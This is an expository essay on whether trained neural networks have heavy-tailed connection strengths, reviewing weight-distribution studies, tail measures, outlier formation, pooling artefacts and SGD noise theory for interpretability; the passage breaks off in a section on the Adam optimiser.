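# Heavy-tailed connection strengths in trained neural networks and the search for influential pathways

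## Connection strength and heavy tails: the basic concepts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation, and passes it to units in later layers. A weight is a stored number that multiplies the signal from one unit to another. Usually every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so the weights between two layers form a matrix, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. Even a very small language model has millions of weights.

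Most of these connections are weak, and a few matter far more than the rest. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's internals to work out how it produces its behaviour, cannot inspect millions of connections one by one. If the important connections were also the large ones, researchers could inspect only those.

### Weights, features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars by combining the signals of earlier units that respond to windows and to wheels. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a photograph gives the window unit an activation of 2 and the wheel unit an activation of 3. The weights from these units to the car unit are 0.9 and 0.8, and the car unit has a threshold of 1, so its total is 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 3.2. Units in this network output their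 total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), so the car unit's activation is also 3.2.

In this example, windows and wheels are features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that stands for one recognisable property of the input. The direction can be a single unit, as it is here, or a combination of many. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections (edges) between them, that someone claims carries out a behaviour. The window, wheel and car units and their two edges form a very small circuit. Researchers test such claims by ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its activation with zero or its average, and seeing what changes. Here, setting the wheel unit to zero lowers the car unit from 3.2 to 0.8.

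Most current language models are transformers, which differ from this picture because their layers connect through a shared vector instead of directly to one another. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vector through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. Since layers only add to the stream, an early layer's output stays available to every later layer unless something in between cancels it. Two layers can therefore interact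 strongly even when a dozen others separate them and no stored weight joins them.

### Three meanings of connection strength

The obvious measure of a connection's strength is its stored weight. Much of the evidence concerns stored weights because anyone with a copy of the model can read them. But in a transformer, the size of a stored weight depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would change the individual weights but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. For example, rotating a pair of weights (5, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (3.5, 3.5), which turns one strong connection and one absent one into two moderate ones. Similarly, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and threshold while halving its outgoing weights changes the stored numbers but not what the network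 computes.

A virtual weight avoids much of this. It is the direct linear connection between two components, found by multiplying the matrices between them, and a rotation of the stream cancels out of the product. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama". A transformer can hold that association in the direct path from the input token to the output scores, though no single stored number represents it. Virtual weights far outnumber stored ones. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and counted about 331 million connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs.

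Virtual weights can miss strong connections, because multiplying matrices together ignores the thresholds in between. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in InceptionV1, involving units that detect the boundaries of objects. These units respond to a change between fine texture and smooth surface, in either direction. A texture unit two layers back excites them by one route and inhibits them by another. The two routes cancel when the weights are multiplied, so the virtual weight is about zero, although the connection may be strong on any given image.

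The measured effect of a connection is the change in the model's output when the connection is ablated, averaged over a dataset. Turner, Wu and Batson divide it into effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the model's output distribution, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) when the connection is removed, so it is negative for a harmful connection. Both measures are much closer to what people usually mean when they say a connection matters, but they take more computation and depend on the choice of data.

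Adding one more step to the car example shows that a large weight can have no effect on a particular input. Suppose a unit for hairy texture feeds a fur unit with weight 0.5, the fur unit has a threshold of 1, and the fur unit feeds the car unit with weight −5, by far the largest weight in the example by magnitude. The photograph of the car contains a little hairy texture, which gives the texture unit an activation of 1. The fur unit's total is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, so its output is zero, and the car unit receives −5 × 0 = 0. The car unit would stay at 3.2 if the weight of −5 were deleted or changed to −500. Turner, Wu and Batson use this fact to save computation. When the source unit is inactive, they don't need to test the effect of removing the weight, because they know it would change nothing.

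With a dog on the bonnet, hairy texture rises to 4, the fur unit's output becomes 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, and the car unit's total falls to 3.2 − 5 = −1.8, which switches it off. The weight between the two units is the same with or without the dog. Its importance depends on how often dogs and cars appear in the same photograph, which can't be determined from the weight matrix alone.

### What makes a tail heavy

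Whether a few connections are much stronger than the rest depends on the distribution of connection strengths, which is easier to judge against a baseline. Training usually starts from random weights drawn from a Gaussian, or bell curve, and Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, uses the magnitudes of Gaussian weights as a fixed reference for trained ones. Extreme values are very rare in a Gaussian. In a million draws, we expect fewer than one to lie more than five standard deviations from the mean.

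A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian of the same spread. Probability theorists often reserve the term for tails that fall more slowly than any exponential. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, is a mild case that the stricter definition excludes. About 850 in a million of its draws lie beyond five standard deviations. The Student-t distribution looks like a Gaussian in the middle, but its tails fall as a power of the distance from the center, and its degrees of freedom set that power. With three degrees of freedom, about 3,200 draws in a million lie beyond five standard deviations. A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is Gaussian. Lognormals tend to arise where many independent factors multiply, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, determines how unequal the values are. In a power law, the probability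 of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α).

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold leaves one-eighth as many values above it when α = 3 and half as many when α = 1. A Student-t distribution has a tail index equal to its degrees of freedom. Gaussian, Laplace and lognormal tails eventually fall faster than any power, so strictly they have no finite index. But a lognormal with a large σ can look like a power law over a wide range of sizes, so fitting distribution families to real weights requires care. Some authors also quote the exponent of the density, which is α + 1.

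Kurtosis, another common measure, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for any Gaussian. Westfall (2014) argued in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* that kurtosis can be interpreted unambiguously only in terms of the tails, although textbooks long described it as a measure of how pointed the peak is. It works well only when the departure from the Gaussian is mild. A sample's kurtosis cannot exceed the number of values in the sample, so when the true kurtosis is very large or infinite, the measured kurtosis largely reflects the sample size and a few of the largest values.

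A cruder measure is the ratio of the largest magnitude to the 99th percentile, the magnitude that only 1% of values exceed. It does not assume a particular family of distributions, but it grows with the number of values, so it suits comparisons between matrices of similar size. The table gives these measures for weights that are positive and negative equally often. For the lognormal and the power law, the named distribution describes the magnitudes of the weights. The table uses the magnitude that one draw in a million exceeds as the maximum.

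| Distribution | Kurtosis | Maximum ÷ 99th percentile | Share of total magnitude in the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 1.9 | 3.6% |
| Laplace | 6 | 3 | 5.6% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | infinite | 22 | 8% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 55 | 11 | 9% |
| Power law, α = 2 | undefined (infinite variance) | 100 | 10% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ | about 1,450 | 75% |

The measures can rank distributions differently. Far enough out, a power law with α = 2 has a heavier tail than any lognormal, yet its largest 1% of values hold only a tenth of the total, compared with three-quarters for the lognormal with σ = 3. Heavy-tailed weights therefore do not always have most of their strength in a few weights, because this depends on the family of distribution and its parameter.

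### How much the largest 1% hold

The shares in the last column come from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to study incomes. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (Kobayashi, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2019) describes it as relating the cumulative share of households, from the poorest up, to their cumulative share of income. If we replace households with connections and income with magnitude, the share of the strongest 1% is one minus the curve's value at 99%.

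For a lognormal the answer has a simple form:

share = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and z is the normal quantile at the cut, which is 2.326 for the top 1%. The formula follows from writing each magnitude as a constant times e^(σZ), where Z is standard normal. Computing the share of the total above the cut means weighting each value of Z by the corresponding magnitude, which shifts the centre of the normal density from 0 to σ. The share is then the probability that a normal variable centred on σ exceeds z. The constant cancels, so the share doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights.

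With σ = 1 this gives Φ(−1.326), or about 9%. With σ = 3 it gives Φ(0.674), or about 75%. For a Gaussian, both tails count as large, so the cutoff is 2.576 standard deviations on either side, and the share is e^(−2.576²/2), or about 3.6%. If all connections were equally strong, the share would be 1%.

The same set of connections can fall near either end of this range, depending on what is measured. Turner, Wu and Batson examined the virtual weights from one token, "IN", to each of the 4,096 tokens that could come next. These weights are approximately Gaussian, and the median magnitude is about a third of the largest, so the top 1% can hold at most about 6% of the total. The effectiveness of these connections is roughly lognormal and spans ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. For 4,096 lognormal values, that implies a σ of about 2.6 and puts about 60%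 of the total in the top 1%. Part of the difference is an artefact, since effectiveness depends on the square of the weight, but squaring alone would raise the top 1%'s share for a Gaussian only from 3.6% to about 8%. Most of the difference arises because nearly all continuations are very improbable after "IN".

### Whether the strongest connections reveal the mechanism

If a few connections held nearly all the strength, one could keep those, discard the rest, and work out the mechanism from what remained. Much early circuit work proceeded roughly this way. Voss and colleagues write that they generally looked at the largest weights because the long tail of small ones soon becomes impractical to inspect. Here "tail" refers to the weak end of the distribution, not the heavy tail of large values. They did not know how much of the mechanism depended on the small weights, but suspected it could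 be a lot.

There is some evidence that the approach can work. Olah and colleagues studied units that detect curves and found that strong weights from simpler curve detectors seemed to matter most. They then used their understanding of the circuit to set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement mimicked the original detectors to a significant degree. I would not expect a wrong account of the circuit to pass this test.

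 Curve detectors are a favourable case, though, and the same article mentions many smaller weights whose role its authors did not understand.

The approach can fail because a connection's size may not match its influence. The weight of −5 from the inactive fur unit is an invented example. In a real one, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. A list of the strongest connections from "IN" would therefore start with one that never helps the model.

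It can also fail because weak connections can add up. Suppose the car unit had 10,000 further inputs, each contributing 0.02, less than a hundredth of what the wheels contribute. If these contributions all have the same sign, their sum has size 200 and the wheels hardly matter. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, but the typical size of the sum is still 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, close to the 2.4 from the wheels. Weak connections can matter even when the tail is very heavy. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 3, the weakest 99% still account for a quarter of the total magnitude.

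## What the weights of trained networks look like

Stored weights are the easiest connection strengths to measure, but researchers have disagreed about their distribution for decades. Ding notes that Bellido and Fiesler asked in 1993 whether networks trained by backpropagation (the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight) have normally distributed weights. Some groups find heavy tails in almost every network they examine, while others find a bell curve in models with billions of weights. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups count different weights and measure different parts of the distribution.

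### Small networks and image classifiers

Much of the earlier evidence comes from networks that classify images. Designers of Bayesian neural networks must specify in advance which weight values are plausible, and they usually choose a Gaussian distribution. To test whether this choice is realistic, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained ordinary networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using random batches of examples. They added no penalty on large weights, since a penalty could have shaped the distribution. In two three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, the tails were clearly heavier than Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution matched them reasonably well.

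They also fitted a Student-t distribution to each layer of ResNet-20, a deeper network trained on small photographs. The early layers had few degrees of freedom, which means heavy tails. The later layers had so many that their weights were approximately Gaussian, so whether this network's weights look heavy-tailed depends on the layer examined.

Qu, Wardak and Gong (2022), in *Extended critical regimes of deep neural networks*, fitted a stable distribution to each of 699 weight matrices from 10 pretrained networks in the PyTorch software library and found heavy tails in almost all of them. Stable distributions are the possible limits of sums of many independent random quantities. The Gaussian is the member with α = 2, and every member with α below 2 has a power-law tail with index α. More than 99% of the matrices had a fitted α below 1.95. The Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for normality,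 rejected a Gaussian for 99.57% of the matrices.

These results show that the weights aren't exactly Gaussian, but not how heavy their tails are. The Gaussian is the only stable distribution with finite variance. Fitting a stable distribution to Student-t weights with a tail index of 5, which have finite variance, would give some α below 2 and greatly overstate the tail. One of the matrices, from the image classifier AlexNet, has over 650,000 weights, and with that many, the normality test can reject a Gaussian because of a deviation too small to matter.

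Qu and colleagues also followed one network as it trained on handwritten digits for 550 epochs (passes through the training data). Its weights started out Gaussian and stayed that way for about 200 epochs. By about epoch 220 they had settled into a heavier-tailed distribution, so in this network the tail came from training.

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) fitted four distributions to the weight magnitudes in about 5,000 matrices from small image classifiers with two to four layers. They first divided every magnitude by the largest in its network, then fitted the beta distribution and truncated versions of the exponential, normal and Pareto (power-law) distributions. The truncated Pareto usually had the highest likelihood in deeper networks and later layers, while the truncated normal often had the highest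 in the first layer. Because the rescaling caps magnitudes at 1, the truncated Pareto's better fit mostly reflects how the weights cluster near zero and is not evidence of a power-law tail in the usual sense.

### Student-t or Gaussian in large models

Engineers often store each weight of a large language model in four bits to save memory. Four bits allow sixteen distinct values, and the best choice of values depends on how the weights are distributed. A popular format called NF4 is designed for weights that follow a Gaussian distribution.

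Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, tested that assumption on 30 networks and concluded that a Student-t distribution describes most of them better. Among the language models, the fitted degrees of freedom, averaged over layers, were 6.8 for LLaMA2-7B, 7.3 for Yi-6B, and about 13 for the older BERT and FLAN-T5. The image classifiers ResNet18 and ResNet50 had heavier tails, with 2.7 and 3.0 degrees of freedom. For BERT and BLOOM-7B, the best Gaussian fit the weights more closely than the best Student-t. The team also designed a four-bit format based on a Student-t with five degrees of freedom, which raised the average accuracy of LLaMA2-7B by 0.76% compared with NF4. This improvement supports their conclusion without relying on a goodness-of-fit test, although a format that allows each weight only sixteen values can't reveal much about the rarest extremes. The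 published entries for BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B are identical to the last digit, for both weights and activations, so at least one is probably a copying error.

Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, examined nine large models for language, vision or both and concluded, contrary to reports of heavy tails, that the weights "truly follow a Gaussian distribution". For each matrix, they discarded values more than three standard deviations from the mean, then computed the kurtosis of the rest. The averages for the nine models ran from 2.83 to 3.33, close to the Gaussian value of 3.

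But after that filter, kurtosis should be compared with 2.83 rather than 3, because cutting off a Gaussian at three standard deviations removes its tails too. Eight of the nine models are above 2.83, at 3.02 or more. The filter would remove 0.27% of the weights from a Gaussian, but it removed more from these models, including 0.49% in LLaMA-7B (about 82,000 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix) and 0.82% in ConvNeXt-xlarge.

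The ninth model, LLaVA-NeXT, matches a Gaussian on both measures, with 99.73% of weights kept and a kurtosis of 2.83. To two decimal places, its kurtosis also has zero spread across layers and modules. This would be very unusual for a trained model but is what freshly initialised weights would give, so the trained values may never have loaded.

Si and colleagues describe an ideal weight matrix as a truncated Gaussian with a few outliers scattered through it. Their claim therefore concerns the body of the distribution, and their method was not designed to measure the tail.

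### Weibull fits, one matrix at a time

Ding fitted each weight matrix separately, so the parts of a transformer can be compared. Each layer, or block, has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on each of the others, and its value and output matrices carry the information. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

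A Weibull distribution describes magnitudes by the rule

P(|w| > x) = exp(−(x/λ)^k)

where λ sets the scale and k the shape. With k = 1 the magnitudes are exponential, as they are for Laplace weights. A smaller k means that the magnitudes are more unequal, with more of them far below the typical size and more far above it. If F is the fraction of magnitudes below x, then plotting ln(−ln(1 − F)) against ln x turns a Weibull into a straight line with slope k. Ding sorted the magnitudes in each matrix, dropped the smallest 10% and the largest 10%, and fitted a line to the middle 80%. Gaussian weights don't follow a Weibull exactly, but the procedure gives k = 1.205 for them, whatever their scale. Ding checked this on the untrained starting weights of Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, and the fits agreed.

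The two studies used different filters, so the table shows what each procedure gives for distributions with known tails. It also shows the share of total magnitude in the largest 1% of weights.

| Distribution of weights | Kept within 3 standard deviations | Kurtosis of the kept weights | Weibull shape k, middle 80% | Share in the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 99.73% | 2.83 | 1.21 | 3.6% |
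| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 99.27% | 3.11 | 1.18 | 4.4% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 98.83% | 3.48 | 1.15 | 5.5% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 98.62% | 4.39 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| Laplace | 98.56% | 3.91 | 1.00 | 5.6% |

Both filters hide much of a heavy tail. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has infinite kurtosis, but cutting it at three standard deviations reduces the kurtosis to 4.39. The eight models that deviate in the data of Si and colleagues kept between 99.18% and 99.51% of their weights and had kurtosis between 3.02 and 3.33. These numbers are close to the row for ten degrees of freedom, so the evidence offered for Gaussian weights fits a mildly heavy-tailed Student-t better. But they are averages over many matrices, which could be a mixture of nearly Gaussian matrices and others with much heavier tails.

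Ding's study covers 12 open models from seven families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. In every model, the median k of the feed-forward matrices fell between 1.186 and 1.204. A Student-t distribution would need about 14 or more degrees of freedom to fall in that range, which suggests that the middle of the weight distribution is very nearly Gaussian.

In Pythia, training replaced nearly all the values in these matrices but left the shape of their distribution almost unchanged from the Gaussian they started with. Ding found that in 347 of 360 matrices, the total change during training was larger than the starting matrix (measured by the root of the summed squares). The final weights also pointed in a largely new direction. These results rule out the explanation that the matrices look Gaussian because training hardly moved them, and Ding does not claim to know the actual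 reason.

The query and key matrices behave differently. In the two OLMo models their median k was between 0.76 and 0.99, below the Laplace value, and one key matrix had a k of only 0.25. In the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen models the medians were between 1.10 and 1.16. Unlike the OLMo models, these models share each key matrix among several sets of queries. Ding suggests that sharing may limit how far the weights drift, but the models also differ in training data, size and training settings, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

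A low k can come from an excess of tiny weights as well as from unusually large ones, because the fit uses the logarithm of the magnitude, which gives values near zero a lot of influence. The OLMo query and key matrices have many weights with magnitudes as small as 0.00001, more than any of the three families Ding tried could account for.

Those three families were the Weibull, gamma and lognormal, compared on 1,220 matrices from six of the models. The lognormal almost never fitted best. When Ding extended the fitted curves to the 99th percentile, which the fits had not used, the lognormal typically missed by a factor of four to ten. The lognormal therefore describes stored weights poorly, though this may not be true of other kinds of connection strength. The Weibull fitted best in at least 92% of matrices in most groups, but it also fitted best in all the matrices from the start of training,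 which were essentially Gaussian. The result therefore shows only that the Weibull was the closest of the three. Ding did not include the Student-t, so the comparison can't settle the disagreement between the two earlier studies.

The two studies seem to conflict on Mistral-7B. Dotzel and colleagues report an average of 1.66 degrees of freedom for the model, the lowest in their published table. Fitting a Weibull distribution to a Student-t with tails that heavy would give a k of about 1.0. Ding found a k of about 1.2 in Mistral's feed-forward matrices and at least 1.10 in its query and key matrices. Unless the studies used different versions of the model, at least one of these fits is inaccurate in the middle of the distribution.

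Across most of this range, the share of total magnitude held by the largest 1% of weights rises by only a few percentage points. For a Weibull with k = 0.76, at the low end of the OLMo medians, that share would be about 8% if the curve held beyond the fitted range. In most of these matrices, therefore, the other 99% of weights hold nearly all the total magnitude.

### Outliers outside the fitted range

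Ding's k would not change if the largest 10% of weights in a matrix were a thousand times larger. Ding intended this robustness and measured the extremes separately, using the ratio of the maximum to the 99th percentile in each block. This ratio would be about 2 for Gaussian weights, but it was much larger in all eight of the models where it could be measured.

| Model | Median ratio across blocks | Largest ratio in any block |
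|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 7.2 | 15.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| Pythia-410m | 8.0 | 19.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 11.3 | 21.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.6 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-1-7B | 27.7 | 107.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3 | 40.4 |

The outliers develop during training. Ding followed the attention output and feed-forward weights of Pythia-70m through its checkpoints. At step 1, the tail contained no more large values than expected from the body of the distribution. By step 5,000, a single weight was far larger than the rest, with a magnitude of about 1.0, or 9.8 times the 99th percentile. By the last step, 143,000, it had reached 1.2, or 14.3 times the 99th percentile. The shape of the body barely changed over the same period.

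The ratios alone don't prove that a few weights are isolated from the rest. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom would also produce large maxima, about 9 times the 99th percentile in a block of some 3 million weights, like Pythia-70m's, and about 20 times in a block of some 200 million, like OLMo-1-7B's. But it would also produce many weights of intermediate size and a visibly non-Gaussian middle. Most of the feed-forward matrices have a nearly Gaussian middle, and in the Pythia-70m histograms only one or a few weights are separate from the rest. A Gaussian body with a few isolated outliers therefore describes the Pythia-70m weights better than any single smooth distribution.

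This resolves much of the apparent contradiction between the studies. The filter that Si and colleagues used removes every such outlier, and a Student-t fit represents a few extreme values and a slightly non-Gaussian body as one smooth tail. Kurtosis has the opposite bias. It is 446 above the Gaussian value in the most extreme block of OLMo-1-7B. Yet in Ding's data it could not distinguish the OLMo query and key matrices from feed-forward and other matrices, despite a large difference in k.

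A few isolated weights add almost nothing to the total magnitude, so an analysis of how strength is distributed among the weights can safely ignore them. However, deletion experiments show that an analysis of what the network does may need to account for them.

### Tails that come from pooling

Heavy tails can also appear when nobody has measured a heavy-tailed matrix. If one mixes Gaussian weights with mean zero but different standard deviations σ, the kurtosis of the mixture is

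3 × (mean of σ⁴) ÷ (mean of σ²)²

which is greater than 3 unless all the standard deviations are equal. The matrices with small σ supply the sharp peak, and those with large σ supply the apparent tail.

Pythia-70m is a clean example because its starting weights are Gaussian by construction. The matrices that read from the residual stream start with 1.9 times the standard deviation of those that write to it. Ding found k = 1.205 for each matrix on its own at the start of training. Pooling the attention output and feed-forward matrices at step 1 lowered k to 1.153, about what a Student-t distribution with five or six degrees of freedom would give. By the formula above, the pooled kurtosis is about 4.1. In Pythia-6.9B, the starting ratio between the two standard deviations is 8, which would raise the pooled kurtosis to about 6.5 even though none of the individual matrices is heavy-tailed.

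In Pythia-6.9B, the scales converge during training to within a factor of about 1.3, so pooling matters less in the finished model. Some pooling may also affect Ding's outlier ratios, since they are for whole blocks, but scale differences that small can't turn a ratio of 2 into one of 14.

Separating the matrices doesn't always remove the problem, because the rows and columns of one matrix can also differ in scale. Some feed-forward matrices in the early blocks of the larger Qwen models have a k of 0.6 or less, which looks like a very heavy tail. Ding found that in the second block of Qwen2.5-7B, 5,031 of the 18,944 hidden units in the feed-forward part have incoming and outgoing weights about ten times smaller than those of the other units. Plotting the two groups separately gives two ordinary single-peaked distributions. The low k reflects about a quarter of the units being nearly switched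 off, and doesn't show whether a few connections are exceptionally strong.

The same ambiguity affects every Student-t fit in the literature because, as Fortuin and colleagues point out, a Student-t distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different scales. A good fit is therefore equally compatible with weights that are individually prone to extreme values and with Gaussian weights whose scale varies from row to row. Telling these apart requires looking at where the large weights are in the matrix, which a histogram doesn't show.

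### Heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed weights

Some of the best-known claims about heavy tails in neural networks concern the spectra of weight matrices rather than individual weights. Martin and Mahoney study the spectrum of a weight matrix W, meaning the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly W amplifies signals along one direction, and its square root is called a singular value. According to Qu and colleagues' summary of this work, the spectra of trained networks have power-law tails across many architectures.

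If the entries of a matrix are independent and Gaussian, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has a sharp upper limit. For a large square matrix, this limit is four times the average eigenvalue. A heavy-tailed spectrum therefore shows that the weights are not independent Gaussians. The cause could be heavy-tailed individual weights, which Qu and colleagues investigated, but they note that correlations between the weights could also produce such a spectrum.

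A constructed example shows that correlation is enough. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns whose eigenvalues follow a power law with tail index 2, so that the largest is about 32 times the average. Choose the directions at random, by writing the matrix as W = USVᵀ, where U and V are random rotations and S is the diagonal matrix of singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. Each weight is then a sum of 4,096 terms:

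W_ij = Σ_k s_k U_ik V_jk

Each weight is a sum of contributions from many directions, and even the strongest direction contributes only 0.8% of the variance, so the distribution of weights is very close to Gaussian. Its kurtosis is approximately 3 + 6 × Σs_k⁴ ÷ (Σs_k²)², or 3.003, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. A histogram of the 16.8 million weights would look like a bell curve. Shuffling the weights into random positions would not change the histogram, but it would reduce the largest eigenvalue from about 32 times the average to about 4 times.

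There are hints of this combination in real networks. In the ResNet-20 that Fortuin and colleagues trained, the later layers had the most nearly Gaussian weights, yet neighbouring weights within a filter were more strongly correlated there than in the early layers. The study did not report the spectra, so this shows only that Gaussian-looking weights can be far from independent. Si and colleagues treat the weights of large models as both Gaussian and independent, but the shape of the histogram can't show that they are independent.

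The two kinds of heavy tail require different searches. If a few individual weights are very large, sorting the weights will find them. In the constructed matrix, sorting would not reveal the strongest direction, because it is spread across all the weights and none of them stands out. Singular values would reveal it, and they have the advantage of not changing when the residual stream is rotated.

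## How training makes a few weights large

The random weights at the start of training contain no outliers, so any very large weights in a finished network must have grown. Researchers have looked for the cause in the randomness of training, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the task. The theory based on randomness is the most developed, but it fits large language models poorly.

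### Noise that multiplies

The random batches in stochastic gradient descent make its steps noisy. Part of this noise multiplies the weights, though it is common to treat the noise as something added to them. This happens even in a model with a single weight.

Suppose the model predicts y from x as wx, and the loss on one example is ½(wx − y)². The gradient is x(wx − y), so a step with learning rate η changes w to

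w' = w − ηx(wx − y) = (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy

The updated weight is w' = A·w + B, where A = 1 − ηx² and B = ηxy. Both A and B are random because each step uses a different example. With η = 0.1, and leaving B aside, an example with x² = 5 gives A = 0.5, which halves the weight. An example with x² = 25 gives A = −1.5, so the step overshoots and leaves the weight 1.5 times as large with the opposite sign.

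If the two kinds of example are equally common, the weight usually shrinks, because one step of each kind together multiply its size by 0.75. But about one in a thousand runs of ten steps consists entirely of overshoots, which multiply its size by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. B keeps the weight from shrinking to zero between such runs.

After many steps the distribution of w settles, and A determines its tail. Suppose that P(|w| > t) is approximately Ct^(−α) for large t. When w is large, B hardly matters, so |w'| exceeds t when |w| exceeds t/|A|. Averaging over A gives

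P(|w'| > t) ≈ E[C(t/|A|)^(−α)] = Ct^(−α) × E|A|^α

One more step can't change a distribution that has already settled, so the extra factor must equal 1:

E|A|^α = 1

*The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) proves a version of this for linear regression with many weights, where A is a matrix. The tail can be a power law with infinite variance even when the data are Gaussian. For a single weight, the result needs two further conditions. The average of log|A| must be negative, or the distribution never settles. The values of log|A| also must not all be multiples of one number. If they were, as when each step either halves or doubles the weight, the tail would have ripples.

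In the example, solving (0.5^α + 1.5^α)/2 = 1 gives α = 1, a tail so heavy that the average size of the weight is infinite. If the overshoots multiply the weight by 1.2 instead of 1.5 (x² = 22 instead of 25), α rises to about 3.6. The table shows this and other variations.

| Version of the example | Size of A | Tail index α | Fall in frequency when the threshold rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
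| Original | 0.5 or 1.5 | 1 | 10 times |
| Smaller overshoot | 0.5 or 1.2 | 3.6 | 3,700 times |
| Original, two examples per batch | 0.5 (three times in four) or 1.5 | 3.2 | 1,600 times |
| Smaller overshoot, with weight decay | 0.4 or 1.3 | 2.4 | 270 times |
| Growth by 1.2 without overshoot, with weight decay | 0.4 or 1.1 | 7.3 | 18 million times |

A batch of two thins the tail because A is then an average over both examples, and a large overshoot requires two large inputs at once. For Gaussian inputs, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues prove that α rises with the batch size and falls as the learning rate, the variance of the inputs or the number of weights increases (the first three results require α to be at least 1). The variance of the weights becomes infinite once the learning rate reaches

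2b / (σ²(d + b + 1))

where b is the batch size, d the number of weights and σ² the variance of each input. With 100 weights and σ = 1, this threshold is about 0.02 for single examples and 0.33 for batches of 20.

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) extends the argument beyond linear regression. If an optimiser brings the weights closer together on average but sometimes drives them apart, no matter how large they are, the tail of their distribution lies between two power laws. If |A| never exceeds 1 and B has light tails, the weights have light tails too.

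### Many runs and one network

The theorem describes how the weights would vary across many repeated training runs. It doesn't directly describe the histogram of weights in one network, which can be completely different.

The theory is most precise for linear regression with Gaussian inputs of equal variance in every direction. If the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise, no direction is special, so the vector of errors in the weights is equally likely to point anywhere. The length of this vector is heavy-tailed across runs, but within a single run with 100 weights, the individual errors look almost exactly Gaussian. The heavy tail appears only when runs whose errors have different scales are pooled, much as pooling Gaussian matrices produces an apparent tail. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues compared separate runs in their simulations of this case, using 1,600 for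 each setting.

Training a neural network many times would have taken too much computation, so the researchers treated the weights in each layer as independent draws from a stable distribution and estimated its α. They trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits and small photographs for 10,000 steps, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 1 to 10. In each layer, the estimated α was closely related to the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and higher ratios gave a lower α, which means heavier tails. In an 11-layer image classifier, layers 2 to 8 followed the same pattern, but layers 1, 9 and 10 had an α of about 2, the Gaussian value.

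This is some evidence that noise matters in real networks, but the comparison has a confounder. The number of steps was fixed, so a network with a thousand times the learning rate could also move much further from its starting weights. The lighter tails at low learning rates may therefore partly reflect weights that had hardly changed. The differences between layers also need another explanation, because every layer in a network had the same learning rate and batch size.

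### Adam, weight decay and a finite run

Developers usually train large language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. In the one-weight example, a weight ten times larger makes both the gradient and the divisor about ten times larger, so the step size stays close to the learning rate. An overshoot therefore adds a limited amount to the weight instead of multiplying it. Hodgkinson and Mahoney acknowledge that Adam and momentum (which averages gradients over several steps) can prevent heavy tails.

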